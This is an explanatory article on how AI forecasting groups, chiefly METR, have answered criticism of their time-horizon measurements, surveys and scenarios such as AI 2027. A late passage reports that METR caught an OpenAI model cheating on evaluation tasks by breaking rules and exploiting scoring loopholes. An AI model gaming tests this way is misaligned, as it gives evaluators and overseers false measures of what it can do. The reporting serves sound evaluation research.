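# How AI forecasting groups have responded to outside criticism

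## The forecasting groups and how to tell whether a criticism changed anything

AI forecasters try to estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve, when it will reach particular milestones and what will follow. Few people do this full time, and five small research organisations produce most of the numbers that newspapers and officials quote: METR, Epoch AI, AI Impacts, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. Statisticians, economists, journalists and other forecasters have criticised their work. Some of the numbers have since changed, but it is harder to establish whether the criticism caused the changes.

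### The five groups

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, the oldest of the groups, in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Grace still leads its research, now from within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The group is best known for a series of surveys that ask AI researchers when they expect machines to outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which gathered answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. People quote the survey largely because of its size, and Pillay (2024), in *TIME*, introduced it as the largest of its kind. AI Impacts ranks an article on an earlier round 16th among the most discussed journal articles of 2017. The group has had little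 funding. By July 2022 it had received just over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that recurs below, and about $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation.

Epoch, now Epoch AI, started in April 2022 with a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It collects data on trends in AI and studies what might slow them. It also worked with OpenAI to build FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, totaling about $48 million; nearly half of that arrived in October 2026. Epoch AI also takes contracts from AI companies and holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. It makes no policy recommendations and wants full editorial independence. The EU AI Office and the British government's technology department have consulted it.

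METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) became a separate organisation in 2023. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations pay for most of its work. It accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it a good deal of free use of their models, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR became famous for a chart of leading models' 50% time horizon, which it has published since March 2025. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces the figure from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude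 Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing from the measure but grants that researchers and journalists treat it as a bellwether.

The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research within a year. The scenario has two endings, one of which is fatal to humanity. The group reported about a million visitors to the website, coverage in the *New York Times* and about 35 role-playing exercises on the same theme. It discloses that most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. A later publication, AI 2040, describes what the group thinks should happen instead.

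The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) mostly gathers other people's forecasts. It builds on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying the accuracy of expert predictions. FRI's *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters, as well as adversarial collaborations, joint projects in which people who disagree choose in advance questions or tests that might locate or resolve their dispute. Open Philanthropy funded Tetlock's planning in October 2021, then gave the institute $6.3 million over three years and a further $1.07 million to pay for a standing panel of AI experts. People quote FRI's numbers because they come from many forecasters, some with a record of being right.

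These groups are connected through funders, people and joint work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported four of the five, and Open Philanthropy three. Kokotajlo and Tegan McCaslin both once contributed to AI Impacts, and McCaslin later joined the core team that launched FRI. Epoch AI worked with METR on a software benchmark. These ties don't make the groups' numbers wrong, but they do mean that some criticism probably passes privately between people who know each other, where outsiders can't trace it.

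### Trends, models, surveys and scenarios

METR's time horizon is a measured trend. Its researchers test AI models on a fixed set of tasks, convert the results into a length of time, and plot that against the models' release dates. A critic can ask whether the tasks resemble real work, whether each point is based on enough people and tasks, and whether the statistics suit the data. Because METR publishes its data and code, a critic can also redo the analysis. Fithian (2026) did this for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are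 Wrong*, Naam instead uses figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which he reads as showing much shorter horizons in real work. A critic can also question the extrapolation, because the trend could change next year even if the measurements are sound.

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns assumptions, such as how quickly time horizons double, into a spread of dates. The AI Futures Project publishes models of this kind. Critics can challenge a model's structure or inputs, or point out mistakes in its code. Anyone who has the code can also easily change a single assumption and run the model again.

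A survey records what a group of people believed at one moment. The obvious criticisms are about who answered, how the wording influenced them, and whether they had any special insight. Grace and colleagues concede the last point, since their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Nobody can go back to October 2023 and ask better questions, so critics mostly have to wait for the next round.

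A scenario is a story with dates, and Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, told the podcast AXRP in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that a concrete story gives other people something definite to disagree with. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true as written. Lifland gave the specific goals that the AIs acquire in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Showing that one such detail is improbable therefore does little damage to the scenario, because its writers thought so too. Critics do better to challenge the parts the writers meant as their best guess, above all the timing.

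AI 2027 was published with a timelines model, but the model was mostly not the source of the dates in the story. Lifland explained that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the authors changed little and used the model mainly to explain their reasoning. A critic could therefore discredit the model without disproving the story, though the story would have less support. Criticism of one group's work can also apply to another's. Witkin reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, so an objection to METR's measurements is also an objection to forecasts that start from them.

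### What a date in a forecast means

Most dates in this field summarise a probability forecast, in which the forecaster spreads 100 percentage points over the possible years, with more on the likelier ones. One outcome can hardly refute such a forecast. Grace and colleagues' respondents, taken together, gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 passes without it, that will barely count against their forecast. A proper test needs a long record, in which events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Milestones like this one happen only once, so critics argue about methods instead of waiting for the outcome.

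The two common summaries are the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of the event, and the mode, the single most likely year. They can lie well apart. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2025:

| Year of the event | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031 | 6% | 60% |
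| 2032–2035 | 15% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, which at 16% is the most likely single year. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50%. Both come from the same forecast, which gives a 76% chance that the event will *not* have happened by the end of 2027. The median is later than the mode because the forecast has a long tail, with the event arriving at most a few years before 2027 but possibly decades after it.

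According to Lifland, the year in AI 2027's title was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though nearly everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year, or close to it.

Readers who confuse the mode with the median can misjudge whether a criticism changed a forecast. Someone who reads "2027" in one article and "2030" in the next may conclude that the forecaster has made her forecast three years later, when she has only switched from the mode to the median. Readers can also miss a real change if they see only the mode. Suppose a critic persuades the forecaster in the table that some obstacle is more serious than she had thought, and she moves six percentage points from 2028 to the years after 2035. The running total for 2030 falls to 48% and the median moves to 2031, but the mode is still 2027.

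### How a group can respond

A correction is a response in which a group accepts an error and fixes it, changing a published number. For example, the update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page records that on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that restrains a statistical fit. A redesign changes how the group measures, surveys or models from then on. The group may or may not recompute the old numbers.

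A group that responds with a caveat keeps its method but states a limit on what the result shows. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) said the error was usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. Readers often miss such caveats. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was widely repeated, but Lee points out that readers had to hover over a dot to see its range, which ran from 5 to 66 hours.

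A rebuttal gives reasons for rejecting the criticism. For example, when people ask whether another curve would fit its data better, METR answers that it tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025 and that an exponential fitted much better.

If a group doesn't reply at all, it is hard to tell why. The group may have thought the criticism weak, lacked the time to respond or never seen it.

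None of these responses is good or bad in itself. A rebuttal is the right response to a bad criticism, and adding a caveat can be an easy way to keep a bad number in circulation. A group may also change its practice because of a critic who is wrong on the substance.

### Who moved the number

METR's log does not record whether an outsider or METR's own staff found the regularization mistake, so readers cannot tell from it whether to credit outside criticism.

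These forecasts also change when new data arrive, which makes it harder to tell whether a criticism had any effect. The same log has 17 entries between 6 March 2025 and 8 May 2026, on average less than four weeks apart, and 15 of them add results for new AI models, so almost any criticism of METR in those months was soon followed by some change. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved up by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys, so criticism isn't needed to explain the shift. Kokotajlo's median was already moving later before AI 2027 was published.

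The best evidence that a critic changed a forecast comes from rerunning the old model with only the change the critic asked for and comparing the results. Suppose a group's median moves from 2028 to 2031 after a critic finds an error, but the group added new data at the same time. If the old model with only the fix gives 2029, the fix explains one of the three years. The new data alone might also add just one year, in which case the third year appears only when both changes are made and can't be credited to either alone. A rerun measures the size of the fix's effect but doesn't show whether the critic prompted it, since the group might have already found the error itself.

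A change log or acknowledgement that credits the critic by name is better evidence that a criticism led to a change. It links the change to a person and usually to a date, and a group has little reason to credit a critic falsely. But it seldom shows how large the change was, since a group may thank someone for spotting a typo in much the same words as for spotting a broken equation.

The group's own stated reason is weaker evidence than this. It is often the only evidence available, and forecasters know things about their own thinking that nobody else can. But they may misremember, or they may credit a critic to look open-minded or credit the data to look right all along. An explanation the group publishes with the change is more reliable than one it gives in an interview a year later.

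The weakest evidence that a criticism changed anything is that a change came after it, as METR's newest work shows. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest capability results. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Witkin had complained that the old tasks were unrealistic, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. But METR needed longer tasks whether or not anyone had complained, because the best AI models had begun to solve the hardest of the old ones and METR was already warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The open-ended tasks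 are a likelier sign of outside influence, since a shortage of long tasks does not explain them, but METR's researchers had listed the tidiness of their tasks as a limitation in their original paper, before most of the critics wrote.

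## How METR answered criticism of its sample size and statistics

METR turns a model's results on more than 200 tasks into a single length of time. Critics have asked whether there are enough tasks to support that number and whether METR fits the right curve to the results.

### From test results to a time horizon

The current task suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person from about a minute to more than a working day. Another 66 take only seconds, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR groups the tasks into about 80 families because some closely resemble each other.

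METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. If nobody attempts or finishes the task, a researcher estimates the time. David Rein, who helped write METR's original paper, said in an interview that about a third of the times are estimates, according to The Transcript Desk, in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*.

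Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and either passes or fails each attempt. METR fits this curve to the results, separately for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task in human time and p is the predicted chance that the model succeeds. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so halving a task's length doubles the odds if β is 1 and multiplies them by about 1.5 if β is 0.6.

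METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β = 4, which gives t = h·(1/4)^(1/β). The two curves in this table are invented:

| | h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | h = 9 hours, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a 15-minute task | 91% | 97% |
| Chance of success on a 1-hour task | 82% | 90% |
| Chance of success on a 24-hour task | 40% | 27% |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 9 hours |
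| 80% horizon | about 1.2 hours | 2.25 hours |

The first curve has the higher 50% horizon, but the second describes a model that does better on all tasks shorter than about six hours. METR has plenty of short tasks and few very long ones, so its data are often consistent with either kind of curve. Choosing the steeper one lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon.

To get an error range, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and recalculates h each time. It then fits a line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

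### Fourteen tasks between one hour and four

On 19 December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an error range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, posted almost immediately afterwards on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours during 2025, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Passing one or two more of them raises a model's horizon considerably, whether the model has become more capable or its developer happened to train it on similar problems. METR had published the topics of its tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, and AI companies were working on both anyway. The post argued that the companies had every reason to improve at what the chart measured, but didn't accuse them of targeting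 it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours. That range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests.

The critic also suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost by itself. As evidence, the critic recovered much the same trend from each model's overall accuracy and a fixed β of 0.7, without using data on which tasks the model had passed. A METR researcher, replying in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic with a crude straight line and still got an exponential trend. The researcher attributed the trend to the data, in which task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader had dropped the assumed curve and found a similar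 trend with wider error ranges. The critic then said they were starting to think the logistic didn't matter.

METR's researchers had no such answer to the criticism about the 14 tasks. One researcher who co-wrote the original paper agreed that the limited number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people misread the measure. METR published that researcher's note on limitations on 22 January 2026. The critical post may have sped up the note but probably didn't inspire it, because the researcher had already been meaning to write about the problem.

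The 14 tasks are a poor basis for ranking two models released a few months apart. The trend since 2019 is much more reliable. Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours over that period, so even doubling one model's figure barely moves the trend line. But many readers wanted to know whether progress had sped up in the past year, and the answer depends on the part of the chart with the fewest tasks.

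### The larger suite of January 2026

Less than six weeks after the post, on 29 January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. (That 14 is a coincidence; the post had counted tasks of one to four hours.)

The error ranges narrowed. The upper end of Opus 4.5's range had been 4.4 times the estimate and was now 2.3 times. But some of the estimates moved a long way:

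| Model | Old 50% horizon (minutes) | New 50% horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and thought the new ones probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The revision therefore supports one of the December critic's points, that which tasks METR includes affects how fast AI seems to be improving.

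The new suite is also weaker in one respect, because more of the human times for its longest tasks are estimates. METR had measured human times for six of the 14 longest tasks in the old suite but for only five of the 31 longest in the new one.

METR had almost certainly planned this redesign before December. The added tasks came from HCAST, which METR had already built, and they had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. METR also moved its tests to different software and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, which would have been a lot to start and finish in six weeks. METR said it made the change because models were outgrowing the old tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do most of it.

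### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software scored each possible curve by how well it fitted the data, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, β. This regularization pulled every slope towards zero for no good reason. The effect was small for models in the middle of the range. For the strongest models, few tasks were hard enough to show where they began to fail, so the penalty flattened the curve and made the estimated task length for 50% success too long.

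METR made the penalty negligible, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was originally estimated at about 14.5 hours, with a range from six hours to nearly 98, according to Aigazine. The estimate fell about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's log records no other change to the figures in between, so the correction accounts for the whole drop.

It is still unclear who found the mistake. METR explained the error in a note later that month and listed the correction in its progress report, but didn't say in either who had found it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, called it "the specific mistake we made" in the interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed. She said the lesson was that people should always look at their data on a graph, but she didn't say who had noticed the error. METR's code and data were public, so an outsider could have found it.

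The December post had come close to finding this error. It objected that METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran below the model's actual success rate on tasks of half an hour to two hours. A penalty on steep curves would make that kind of misfit worse, though probably only slightly for a model of that strength. But the post attributed the misfit to the logistic function and the small number of tasks, and never mentioned a penalty. Nobody has said that the post led METR to the correction.

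### Other curves, private tasks and uncertain lengths

After finding one mistake, METR checked for others. On 20 March it published Alexander Barry's note *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, which recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Most of these assumptions lowered the leading models' 50% horizons.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than h, but models occasionally fail them, and a few such failures are enough to flatten the whole curve. Barry's oddest result came from altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. A model with that record would be plainly better than the real one, yet the change lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The two invented curves above differ in the same way.

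Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of the eleven was a Weibull curve, which is used in the study of survival times. Barry noted that Gus Hamilton had already fitted one to METR's data. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas 2026) used a method that assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of just under four hours, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes in METR's January table.

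Barry tested which curve predicted best by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking its predictions for the hidden family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. On that curve, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. METR did not adopt this curve, and its log contains no further correction.

Barnes replied that such differences are small compared with the error bars. Rein added that a slightly different set of tasks could change a result by a factor of two. They are right about the sizes, but this only partly answers the criticism. Error bars describe uncertainty in both directions, whereas most of Barry's alternatives lowered the best model's horizon, and they affected that model more than its predecessors. Such a bias can make progress look faster than it is, even if every corrected figure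 stays within its error range.

#### Tasks that models might have seen

A model may do well on a public task because the answer was in its training data. Witkin checked 35 of the HCAST families in the original suite and found that eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions and another ten of tasks with only the problem public. He concluded that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks posed some risk of contamination. METR's figure for the new suite is much lower, at about 15% of all tasks, but METR counted individual tasks rather than families and included only those with both the problem and the solution public.

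Barry removed METR's public tasks and recalculated the models' 50% horizons. Most moved by only 5% to 10%, some upwards, which is reassuring if one accepts METR's count. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them, from 25% to 100% on another, and from 50% to 100% on a third.

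Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry thought the scores were probably genuine, since the model is good at problems where it has to keep improving a measurable result. If he was right, there was no contamination, but five tasks still added nearly five hours to the leading model's horizon. The December critic had also warned of this, guessing that passing the long RE-Bench tasks, by luck or overfitting, would raise a horizon even more than passing the shorter ones.

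#### How long the tasks really take

METR's formula treats each task's length as a known number. Barry estimated that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out for the tasks that appear longest, because those are disproportionately tasks whose lengths METR has overestimated, and a model gets too much credit for passing them.

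Barry tried two ways of measuring the effect. Capping every task at eight hours cut recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other method adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. With the usual logistic curve, this method reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. He warned against relying on those figures, because the true reduction for the leading models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

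In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who had written tasks for METR had already expressed concern about the estimated task lengths, but was surprised to find that the estimates made little difference. The writer suggested that either METR had estimated well or models failed most of the estimated tasks anyway. The second explanation has since weakened, because newer models pass many of the longest tasks.

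Barry's note is an unusually useful caveat because it quantifies each objection. He presented it as a response to METR's own mistake, and the only outside influence on the analysis that he clearly identifies is Hamilton.

### Whether growth is accelerating

The disputes described so far concern individual models' horizons, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is mainly about the trend line through them. It reanalyses the data with a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty along with each model's ability. METR's formula, by contrast, predicts the same difficulty for any two tasks of the same length.

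Four growth curves fitted the data about equally well. One was exponential, with a constant doubling time of about 4.3 months. Two were superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the fourth levelled off. Their forecasts differed widely. The exponential curve predicted a 50% horizon of 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033, while one of the superexponential curves predicted it between July 2028 and March 2032. A METR researcher suggested that results going back to 2019 would favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. The critic added the older models and found that the curves still fitted about equally well. More tasks would make each estimate more precise, but there would still be only a few years of data to extrapolate from.

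The same critic claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR had estimated a horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the critic's analysis gave 0.8 minutes. The critic thought METR's method described a task of typical difficulty for its length, when users care about a task picked at random, which may be much harder. METR's researchers replied that their curve already includes every task of a given length, easy or hard, so it is closer to describing a task picked at random. The critic withdrew the description of METR's method but kept the lower estimate.

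A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that the critic had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. If that is right, the disagreement stems from METR's lack of human times. The statistician was surprised that so few critics had raised that problem, since METR had measured human times for only about five of its roughly 30 longest tasks. The exchange clarified METR's method and led to changes in the critic's text, but METR did not change any of its numbers.

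### Running out of hard tasks

In April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* returned to the shortage of long tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts on 82 tasks of under four minutes, but these results add almost no information about a 12-hour horizon. It asked METR for tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days, and objected that METR's chart cut off the top of Opus 4.6's error range. It also accused METR of never testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, but withdrew this after a reader showed that METR had tested both and found no significant difference.

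A METR researcher posting as LawrenceC disputed the complaint about wide error ranges, arguing that they mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks, which are the same for every model. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy, METR will overestimate every model's horizon, so it can often tell two models apart even when their ranges overlap. LawrenceC fully agreed that METR had too few tasks, calling the shortage a "real problem" and saying that METR's suite could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's horizon.

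LawrenceC thought money alone would not fix the sample size problem. METR and Epoch AI had built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but it turned out to be less representative than the existing suite, and models could do part of it before it was finished. Another reply from METR's side said that HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years, even with incomplete data on how long humans took, and that the cost would grow exponentially with task length. At some point the time horizon might not be worth keeping in its original form. METR was looking at alternatives, such as having AI judge how hard a task is, but many of these would not produce a figure in human hours.

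On 8 May, less than four weeks after the criticism, METR put its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the chart. It needed such a warning anyway, because on the same day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours. The warning is milder than LawrenceC's concession, which covered a model with a 12-hour horizon.

The next difficulty was one that the critics of METR's sample size had not raised. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. Cheating here includes breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in the scoring. METR had three obvious ways to treat those attempts, and R&D World reported what each gave:

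| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier. That rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained that leaving them out discarded some of the most informative tasks. The range without them extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR published the estimates in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve, and said that none was a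 robust measurement.

Adding tasks would make each decision about how to count cheating matter less, but it would not settle how to count it. In January, METR had already removed or rewritten some tasks because models could exploit them, and had said it was working on longer ones, before the April critics asked for them. By the time of the interview with Barnes and Rein, it was also trying more open-ended tasks. Rein described giving a model a couple of sentences about a large piece of software and letting it decide what to build. METR then had people judge the result, but their judgments were still too subjective to turn into a time horizon.

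## How METR answered criticism of what its time horizon means

More tasks would make METR's time horizon more precise, but they wouldn't settle what it means for real work. Critics object that METR's tasks are too tidy and that it timed an unrepresentative group of people. They also doubt that one number can describe abilities that vary between fields, or that succeeding half the time is much use in most jobs. METR has conceded much of this and has run several studies outside its benchmark, but it began the best known before most of the critics wrote.

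### Tidy tasks and a small pool of engineers

Witkin, who wrote the harshest of these criticisms, began with limits that METR had listed in its original paper. Software grades every task, so each one needs a clear right answer. The AI never has to work with or compete against anyone else, seldom has to ration resources, and can usually recover from a mistake. METR's researchers had also rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks, and Witkin thought this should have been METR's main result.

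METR's paper also reported that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR's researchers thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. In AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein said that one of his colleagues wouldn't call any of the tasks messy, because they all have automatic grading and instructions for the model. METR's comparison therefore can't show how fast AI is improving at truly messy work.

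Witkin objected even more strongly to METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. METR had recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The original paper used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Witkin argued that hourly pay still rewarded people for working slowly, since only one person per task could win the speed bonus.

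The pay may also have had the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are. Rein said the bonuses for success could tempt people to abandon a hard task for one they were more likely to finish. METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages, so if slower people give up, only the faster people's times are counted. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Witkin had better evidence from a small test in METR's own paper. METR gave contractors some real problems from its code, and the staff who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin concluded that a model with a five-hour horizon might be replacing only an hour of an expert's work. METR's researchers had found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success on these problems, while the maintainers' times predicted more success than the models had. So it makes more sense to read the horizon as hours of a newcomer's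 work. METR now recommends this reading on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons* page, where it describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also warns that its human times are probably too long for an expert.

METR gave no comment for Witkin's article. Rein had already explained that METR doesn't time randomly chosen people because most people never do this kind of work, so their times would mean little. That is a good reason to hire professionals, but it doesn't justify finding them through METR's own contacts.

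Other defenders told Witkin that the errors don't matter because the trend is more important than any single horizon. If every human completion time is five times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replied that the errors may grow with task length, because expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones.

He is right that this would slow the trend, but the effect may be modest. If METR's times were accurate for its shortest tasks and ten times too long for its longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the trend would still be exponential. By METR's times, the longest of the original tasks took roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Correcting the error would reduce that ratio to 1,000, or from four powers of ten to three, which would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to just over nine months. The trend over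 the past year or two is less certain because it depends on the longest tasks.

### Why hour-long horizons didn't automate hour-long work

Another forecasting group, Epoch AI, raised different objections in a 2025 essay called *Where's my ten minute AGI?* The best model on METR's chart then had a horizon of about an hour, and Epoch AI asked why people were still doing so many tasks that take less time than that, such as writing emails.

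Part of the answer is that horizons differ enormously between fields. A similar analysis of chess would give computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. But on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the best AI in 2025 passed only a little over 40% of the tasks, which took people a median of 112 seconds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, seems to have made a related objection. A reader who commented on Witkin's article recalled that Marcus had expected the exponential trend not to hold outside software engineering.

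The essay's next point was that a model's time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon fell from about an hour at 50% success to about 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 36 seconds, though Epoch AI warned that METR had too little data to extrapolate that far. Epoch AI also noted that METR's human contractors finished only about half of the hour-long tasks they tried, though often for reasons that wouldn't affect an AI, such as boredom.

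The last point was that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. An AI can write a polite reply to a job offer, but it has to be told whether you want the job and when you are free to talk. METR's tasks come with all the information needed to do them.

Epoch AI still accepted the seven-month doubling time as evidence of exponential progress on software benchmarks. It mostly criticized readers who thought AI could now do most of what a person does in an hour, and it doubted that METR's researchers believed this. Models have since reached horizons of 12 hours and more, but all three objections apply to those horizons too.

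METR has a good reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR also says it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends. That similarity is weak evidence, because METR derives both horizons from the same curve.

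### The note of January 2026

METR answered its critics most fully in its note on limitations, where one of its researchers said that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

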